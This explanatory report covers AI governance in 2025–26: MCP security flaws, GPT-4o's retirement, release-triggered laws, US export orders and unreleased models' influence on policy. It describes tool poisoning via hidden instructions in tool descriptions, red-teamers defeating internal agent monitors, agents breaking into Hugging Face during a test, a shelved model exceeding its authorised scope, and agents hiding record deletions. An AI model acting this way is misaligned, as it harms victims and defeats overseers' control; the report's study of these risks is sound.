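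On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software. Eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for influence over the new foundation's direction and budget, according to The Stack. Anthropic said that the protocol's existing maintainers would continue to run it. The transfer gave rivals some assurance that Anthropic would not change the standard to favor itself, but it also left Anthropic less able to impose a safety change by itself.

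The protocol's security problems come partly from its design. The model reads each tool's description, so an attacker can hide instructions there and manipulate the model without touching its code. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. In a "rug pull", a server behaves well until people trust it and then changes.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), by Li and Gao, examined 67,057 servers from six registries. It found 833 vulnerable servers, a little over 1%, and 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. The AI applications did not check the model's choice of tool or the details it sent to that tool. In one demonstration, a user asked for an email to be sent while two servers were offering tools with the same function. The request did not indicate which tool to use, and a malicious server could exploit that kind of ambiguity.

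A November 2025 revision of the protocol added a feature for server identity, a year after the launch, when thousands of servers were already running. Identifying servers should help against impostors, but it would not stop a genuine server from changing its behaviour.

Many operators had still not adopted basic protections the following summer. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found more than 21,000 apparent MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, confirmed that 640 were in real use, and tested 414 of those, finding 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Almost 92% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common method of giving software limited access to an account. The confirmed servers had 687 tools that could run commands on their host computers without any access controls. The share lacking OAuth may be lower among all MCP servers, because outsiders can more easily test a server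 on the open internet than one inside a company's network. Some public servers also offer nothing that needs a login.

Adoption helped researchers find MCP's flaws by giving them thousands of servers to examine, but it made the flaws harder to fix because each operator has to make the repairs separately. Frequent server replacement may make this less of a problem. In Padilla's scans, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, which Padilla attributes to hurried deployment without security checks. Safer settings could spread as servers are replaced, provided the standard software turns them on by default.

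### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. It did so within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, but Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) says five days.

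It is unclear how much safety concerns motivated the removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI presented GPT-5 mainly as a more advanced model, but also said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, which was already known for flattery after an April 2025 update. Restoring GPT-4o therefore kept in use a model that OpenAI considered worse for emotional reliance.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who had used the model as a creative partner called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Others were angry that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them, and Lai found that this complaint helped turn private grievances into a protest about users' rights. The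 posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot show what most ChatGPT users thought, but they do show that a small, committed group can help reverse a decision affecting hundreds of millions of people.

When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users described the loss as a death, a reaction similar to the one over GPT-4o in August 2025. Lai argues that how a company makes such a change can matter as much as the result. Advance notice, or a period with both models available, might have prevented some of the anger in 2025. Neither would have helped people who wanted to keep GPT-4o permanently.

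OpenAI next tried to reduce the risk without removing the model. In September 2025 it began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This led to a new petition against the substitution. The company also made later models friendlier. OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So the protest influenced the design of GPT-4o's successors as well as its retirement date. Users' preference for a warm tone does not show whether those successors also regained some of GPT-4o's capacity to encourage dependence.

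On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had improved its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With some 800 million users, that would be about 800,000 people. The share was low partly because OpenAI offered the model only to paying subscribers and made them select it from a submenu for every new chat.

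OpenAI's public explanation did not mention safety, but officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move people to safer alternatives, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. By then OpenAI faced lawsuits over users' suicides. The Human Line Project, a group that supports victims, had also collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. Those cases are a reason for concern, but they can't establish that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other chatbots. It was the default model in the most popular chatbot for well over a year, so it would probably account for many cases even if the risk per user were the same.

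The second retirement went ahead despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, and outside developers can use the last general versions until 14 January 2027.

Adoption hindered the safety decision in August 2025 and kept the model in ChatGPT for another six months. It also produced much of the evidence of harm that OpenAI had to consider in 2026. By then, OpenAI had made the model easier to withdraw by moving most users to other models and giving those models some of the qualities users missed.

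An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought the protest was itself a sign of danger. As VentureBeat explains the argument, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on people's preferences, and the model became so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it. This could happen without the model wanting to survive. The argument is a plausible explanation for the posts about companionship, but less so for complaints from people who had lost a working tool without notice. People also campaign to keep products that have never flattered them. Loyalty alone is therefore a poor test of whether a model is unsafe, and a company that relied on it could dismiss reasonable complaints.

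### Why some popular systems change quickly

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT quickly on other occasions, despite its many users. In 2024 it suspended Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her, though OpenAI denied imitating her. In April 2025, within three days of releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, the company began to reverse it. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after the model's release.

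Time in use and the lack of an acceptable substitute seem to matter more than the number of users, which does not explain why GPT-4o's first withdrawal failed and these changes succeeded. GPT-4o had been the default for more than a year, and many of its users did not accept GPT-5 as a replacement. By contrast, nobody had built months of work around the April update, and reversing it gave people back a model they knew. These are only a few cases from one company, however, and OpenAI faced different kinds of pressure in each.

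A company can make later changes easier by warning customers in advance. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised versions. It may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, and it advises against relying on preview models for critical work. It can also retire a model sooner when safety or legal compliance requires it, so customers have no guarantee of keeping an unsafe model until the notice period ends, and they would still have to do the work of switching.

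All of these examples involve hosted systems. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o, redirect some of its conversations and finally retire it because the model ran on servers OpenAI controlled. If OpenAI had released the weights, people could have kept their own copies and would have had less reason to protest, but OpenAI could not have redirected their conversations or withdrawn the model.

MCP is harder to change than a hosted system but easier to change than open weights. Its maintainers can revise the standard but cannot make every operator adopt the revision, and a server that runs old software may keep working for years.

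GPT-4o's supporters have increasingly asked for its weights. According to IT之家's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a coalition called opensource4o asked OpenAI in July 2026 to publish the weights of the March 2025 version. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action in its August 2024 system card. None of those categories covers emotional dependence or the encouragement of delusions, the harms that later caused most concern. If OpenAI had released the weights in 2024 because of those ratings, it would have learned about these harms after it could no longer withdraw the model.

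Publishing GPT-4o's weights would have some value for research. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered developers a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o, and in February 2026 it shut off the version that followed ChatGPT's updates, so outside researchers can no longer test it. The wider public seems less interested in the weights. By October 2026, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT, while a petition to release its weights for non-commercial research had 472 signatures. The first petition opened in April 2025, ten months before the second, but the gap is what one would expect if most supporters wanted a chatbot they could open on their phones.

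## How release brings legal duties and outside testing

OpenAI itself decided when to withdraw GPT-4o and when to bring it back. Governments now have more say over the most powerful models, but most of their rules apply only when a company offers a model to outsiders. A company that keeps a model for its own research avoids many of these duties, but not all. California has rules on internal use, and in June 2026 a US export order briefly applied to some of Anthropic's staff.

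### When a model enters the European market

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. The Act defines this as supplying the model in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, as part of a commercial activity. The developer need not charge for it, so free weights and free chatbots can count. Selling access to a few European customers also counts, but a limited release only to American partners would not.

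The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.

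The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers do little about a model that never goes on sale. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Under its preamble, the duties should also not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is hard to say whether this covers an internal model that writes code or produces training data for a chatbot on sale in Paris, because the company might not be able to offer the chatbot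 without it.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold, or after learning that it will. A company planning a European launch may therefore have to report a model that is still in training. It is much less clear that a company with no plan to sell the model would have to report it.

The limits of the duty to report incidents are also unclear. The Act defines a serious incident as something that goes wrong with an AI system, meaning a finished application, but the duty falls on the developers of the underlying models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that reading the definition too literally could defeat the purpose of the duty, and cites the EU's Code of Practice for these developers in support of a broader reading.

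### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It has the strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When such a company deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company would therefore have to publish the report if it gave a model to a bank for security work, but not if it gave the model to an outside tester.

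California's SB 53 covers companies' internal use of AI models as well as public release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* lists the law among measures that have delayed public release or could do so, which is a fair description of its transparency report requirement. But a large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company reviews a model before using it extensively internally, how it handles the risk that an internal model will evade oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

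Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model with no customers could also do this. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size.

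New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

| Law | Main trigger | Main duties at release | Coverage of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Placing a model on the EU market | Documentation and a public summary of training data; for the largest models, risk testing and incident reports | Mostly none, with unclear limits |
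| California's SB 53 | Making a frontier model available to a third party | Public transparency report | Published framework; confidential risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | Largely the same as California's, with faster incident reports |

None of these laws requires a company to get official approval before selling a model, and they leave most of the testing to the developer. California has since gone further with SB 813, which orders a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by January 2028. According to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, that law concerns models released on the market, so outside testing would again follow release.

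### One model, sold or kept

Suppose a Californian company with $5 billion in annual revenue finishes training a model in February 2027, using 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. That puts it above both the European and the American thresholds. The company could sell access worldwide, or it could keep the model in-house to help its researchers write code and run experiments.

| What outsiders would learn | If the company sells the model | If the company keeps it |
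|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | Everyone would know | Some officials might know; the public would depend on an announcement or a leak |
| Its risks | Public summaries in California and New York; fuller documents for the Commission on request | Confidential summaries for state officials |
| Its training data | A public summary in the EU | Nothing |
| Serious incidents | Reports to officials, plus the accounts of users | Confidential reports to state officials |
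| Its behaviour | Anything that customers and researchers find | Only what the company or its invited testers disclose |

The difference is much larger for the public than for officials in Sacramento. Even the officials might learn little about this particular model, because the company must summarise "any assessment" of internal risk and could cover several models in one summary. Summaries are due quarterly, so if the company produced new models as quickly as Google released its Gemini 4 series, it might replace this one before the next summary was due.

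If the company sold the model, its experience might look like Anthropic's with Fable 5. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic examine the model's safeguards. Soon after the launch, another company reported a way around the safeguards, and the US government effectively shut the model down.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

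President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It directs agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies can give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order disclaims any authority to require licences for developing or distributing AI models.

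Ten days later, in a letter dated 12 June, the Commerce Department required one company, Anthropic, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. These were Anthropic's most powerful models, and Fable 5 was available for general use. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer.

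According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department based the order on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule against exports that might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers this use of the department's powers novel. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it control such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

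An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) later named Amazon as the company that raised the concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, with Fable 5. It says the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

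The letter gave no technical details, so outsiders could not judge who was right. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked for the evidence in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models, including those with open weights, had the same capability. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

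The order also affected use inside Anthropic. Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States can count as an export, so Anthropic's foreign-national staff lost the right to use the two models, while their American colleagues kept it. On 26 June the department lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 for those employees and for a list of approved organisations, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that the department removed the remaining controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. AI Futures Notes suggests that the order may have delayed some internal deployment but did not delay development.

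OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a similar but milder restriction. On 26 June, OpenAI offered the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices had requested the limit so that the government could test the model's security first. There was no export order, and OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI promised a general release within weeks and objected to this kind of approval as a long-term arrangement. The post mentions no restriction on OpenAI's own use of the model, and a limit on customers would not have restricted that use.

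Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime", and critics worried that, without published criteria or an appeal process, officials could favour some companies over others (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In August, the White House described its voluntary review process to a few technology companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

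In both cases, the government acted because of a release or a planned one. Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos internally since 24 February, according to AI Futures Notes, and the government had issued no comparable order about that use.

### Why withholding becomes cheaper

If a duty applies only to released models, a company can avoid its cost by keeping a model internal. Suppose a company will use a new model internally whether or not it releases it. Releasing the model would bring in $80 million but also help competitors, which would cost the company $60 million, leaving a net gain of $20 million. If released models must undergo a review that costs $30 million, the company would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it does better to keep it internal. If the review also applies to internal use, the company pays the $30 million either way, and releasing the model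 again leaves it $20 million better off than keeping it internal.

The figures are invented. Complying with the duties in force in 2026 probably costs too little to change many decisions of this kind. Writing a transparency report, for example, costs little compared with the sales of a leading model. Delay costs more, because a company waiting for permission to sell a model loses revenue, but it can usually keep using the model for research. This widens the internal–public gap, the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and the best one the public can use. AI Futures Notes is wary of any policy with this effect unless it also slows development and internal deployment.

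Rules triggered by release can also lead a company to withhold a model from one region while releasing it in others. In 2024 Meta said that it would not release an image-handling Llama model in the EU because of unpredictable regulation, which mainly meant data protection law. It still planned to release the model elsewhere.

AI Futures Notes likewise argues that making companies pay for the harm their models do would discourage release but not internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a counterexample, since it grew out of one of OpenAI's own tests. A company can be liable for what an unreleased model does to others, although a customer's losses are easier to notice and trace than damage from a model outsiders have never heard of.

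### Extending the rules to training and internal use

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would make it harder for companies to avoid legal duties and outside testing by not releasing a model. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had already accepted, would check that a company's safety practices worked as described. A waiting period would limit the use of new models to build stronger ones.

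The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that officials could stop training or deployment if a model reached a set capability level without meeting the matching safety standard. Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that comply to remain liable for carelessness.

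Amodei's outline would require the hypothetical company that kept its model private to assess the model before training and again before internal use, submit it to outside tests, and let evaluators watch its researchers at work. The evaluators matter most because officials cannot easily inspect a model they know about only from its developer. The public would still learn less than it would from a release, since the outline requires companies to disclose serious incidents publicly but does not promise public access to the model.

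Amodei's November outline goes further than Anthropic's earlier proposals, but it is not yet a bill. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, would have let the government block the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophe. In October, a draft bill based on that framework leaked. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company was still working out whether some newer ideas, such as those on pacing, could be written as legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes Cimino in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for a weak law.

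Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators. He also thinks the government should be able to block internal training and use, although he expects disputed judgments because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. He is less keen on tying permission to safety standards and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could at least measure. He doubts that domestic rules can make the risk very small without an agreement with China.

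David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objects to government testing altogether. In August he called an earlier proposal for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He predicted long delays, an advantage for China and rules that favour established companies. His argument about delays would be stronger if officials also had to examine internal models, since companies train many versions that they never sell. How much stronger would depend on how many of those versions counted as new frontier models.

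The agency's size also matters. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examined another proposal, in which a federal body would evaluate every frontier model before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if they missed a deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. But the institute thought the government might do the work faster than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers.

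Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries more about the officials. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the regulator the plan's single point of failure because nothing in the plan would check the people with the power to stop a model. Amodei's answer is a well-defined administrative process, which Anthropic had also called for in June after receiving an order issued without one. The events of June give some support to Le Pogam's worry, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". But they also show that officials can restrict models without a dedicated law, so rejecting such a law would not remove that power.

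Other critics think regulation of this kind is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a ban would apply even to systems that companies kept internal.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that their leaders have called for an AI bill. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

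## How systems kept from the public still influence policy

Amodei's case for compulsory testing began with a model that the public could not use. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In late March, Fortune reported that unpublished drafts, which Anthropic had left publicly accessible, revealed the model's existence, and the company confirmed that it was testing it. On 7 April Anthropic formally announced the model, published a long system card and offered access to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, but it had no plans for a general release. Within about two months, Amodei was using the model as his leading example of why the law had to change.

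### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic staff began using the model in February, six weeks before the company announced it. The company's risk report that month argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, according to a review by METR (2026). That argument did not cover the new model, which was more capable.

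Mythos Preview led other models on 17 of the 18 standard tests in the system card, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. It scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software faults, while Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. On problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. The mathematics score was a large improvement for Anthropic but not for the field, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%.

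Anthropic's most important claim was that the model could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human guidance. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that Anthropic had not compared the model with the conventional programs that already scan code for flaws. Anthropic also gave no false-positive rate for any of its security tests. Both omissions make the danger harder to judge. If a model flags 1,000 flaws and only ten are real, an attacker or a defender has to do a lot of work to find those ten.

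Some evidence came from outside the company. The Decoder reported in May that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos Preview could carry out simulated attacks on networks from start to finish, though the institute expected only weakly defended networks to be at risk at first. Mozilla, which had its own reputation to protect, found the model useful in looking for flaws in its Firefox browser. It fixed what it called a record 423 security issues in April, though it did not credit the model with all of them.

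The UK institute also learned that the final version of Mythos Preview was substantially more capable than the early version it first reviewed. Officials who test an unreleased model can therefore have outdated results without knowing it. If the model were on sale, they could at least rerun the tests.

By May, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which did slightly better than Mythos Preview on similar attack simulations. By that measure, the public model and the withheld one posed comparable risks, but Amodei made the withheld one famous in policy circles. He had an obvious reason to choose his own company's model. Mythos Preview also came first, and the decision to withhold it was news.

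### Amodei's June essay

In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that detailed laws written then might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic had seen this repeatedly with its own safety rules, where a fixed list of requirements could easily lead staff to spend 95% of their compliance effort on things that turned out to matter little.

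Anthropic supported disclosure laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, so that legislators could later use what companies reported to write narrower, stricter laws. Amodei thought Mythos Preview had supplied the evidence for those stricter laws. In his view, it proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance.

Amodei proposed that models above a threshold of computing power undergo compulsory testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. He wanted to limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. He compared the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft in the United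 States.

Mythos Preview directly supports only the part of this proposal that concerns cyberattacks. Amodei's warnings on biology and autonomy are forecasts that such risks "may soon follow". The power to block deployment also fits the example poorly, because Amodei discussed deployment mainly as release, and Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before the announcement. The outline he published in November addressed this by covering training and internal use.

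Amodei does not say in the June essay how much withholding the model cost Anthropic. The cost may have been modest, because the company was short of computing power. Three days before the announcement, it had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software. R&D World also notes that Anthropic's website had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days. Anthropic might have struggled to serve a popular new model to everyone, and so might have missed some sales even if it had released the model.

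It is hard to tell how far the essay influenced officials. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the proposals as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. President Trump had signed an order on voluntary testing on 2 June, which Amodei welcomed as a partial step. The clearest documented effect of Mythos Preview is therefore on Anthropic's own position. This matters because Anthropic is one of the main companies lobbying on the subject, but a change of mind by someone with no stake in the model would be stronger evidence.

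### The Hugging Face breach

The March leak revealed Mythos Preview early, but Anthropic still decided what to publish about its abilities and who could use it. In July 2026, OpenAI had less control over what became public after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face, which had its own reasons to speak as the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

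OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and thought these agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. These details made the case much more useful to people who study loss of control than news of the break-in alone would have been.

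Senator Josh Hawley then opened an official inquiry in early September, according to Axios. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the breach and on wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, according to METR's list of its work. The same day, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the leading AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted the investigation, though it may have changed what investigators asked.

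### A shelved model and unpublished mathematics

The public learned from the Wall Street Journal on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, so the fullest account of a shelved model may remain private. Outsiders knew that OpenAI had found a problem serious enough to cancel a launch, but not how often the problem occurred or what happened to the model afterwards.

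The public can also learn about unreleased models from their output. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, the same model behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

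Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. If the proof checker Lean accepts the proof, they still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, but they don't have to trust OpenAI about the steps of the proof. There is no equivalent check for safety claims. Officials also learn little about the model from a correct proof. For example, it doesn't show how many attempts failed first, how much computing those attempts took, or whether the model follows instructions.

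The table compares these cases with ChatGPT. The dates are those of early public responses, and officials may have acted sooner in private.

| Event | How outsiders learned of it | Early official response | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch, 30 November 2022 | A free public product | Resolution on AI in the US House, late January 2023 | About 8 weeks |
| Mythos Preview, announced 7 April 2026 | Leaked drafts in late March, then a system card and partners' use | US order on voluntary testing, 2 June | 8 weeks |
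| Hugging Face breach, disclosed 16 July 2026 | The victim's announcement, then investigators' reports | Senator Hawley's inquiry, early September | 7 to 8 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported shelved 28 September 2026 | A newspaper report | None known | – |
| OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, 6 October 2026 | Papers and machine-checkable proofs | None known | – |

The similar intervals are mostly a coincidence. One congressman wrote the ChatGPT resolution as a demonstration, while the order on testing was a presidential act that officials may have begun drafting before April. The White House signed an accord with AI companies the day after the report on GPT-6.1 Astra, but one day is too short for the news to have caused it. Officials had also become far more used to AI since 2022, which should have made them quicker to respond in general. The comparison does show that they can act on a system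 the public has never used, but their quickest action that year concerned a product. The US government had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn three days after its release, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### What takes the place of public use

When a model has no public users to find its faults, most of the evidence about them comes through its developer. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, and in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was impressed by how much the company disclosed that it could have withheld, including some alarming information. But his favorable view depended on presuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

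A long document can also rest on little evidence. In its February report, Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model already scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Outside readers could not repeat that survey.

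Incident reports cover only the failures that someone noticed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that analysts ask whether a company's training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. Suppose a company catches its agents deleting records and trains them to stop. If reported deletions then fall from 50 a month to two, that could mean either that the agents have improved or that they have learned to delete records where nobody looks. Leaks have a different weakness, because which facts become public depends on accident or the leaker's choice.

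Evaluators with employee-like access come closest to replacing public scrutiny, and they can examine things that customers never see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how, in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. One METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities in systems that a public release would not have exposed.

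These evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts access and free use of models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments from donors, which should protect it from financial pressure, but companies can still refuse it access. Evaluators also become targets. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

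### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of an AI company's unreleased work appeared on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its research. If AI systems greatly speed up work on better ones, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, and they would appear first inside the company.

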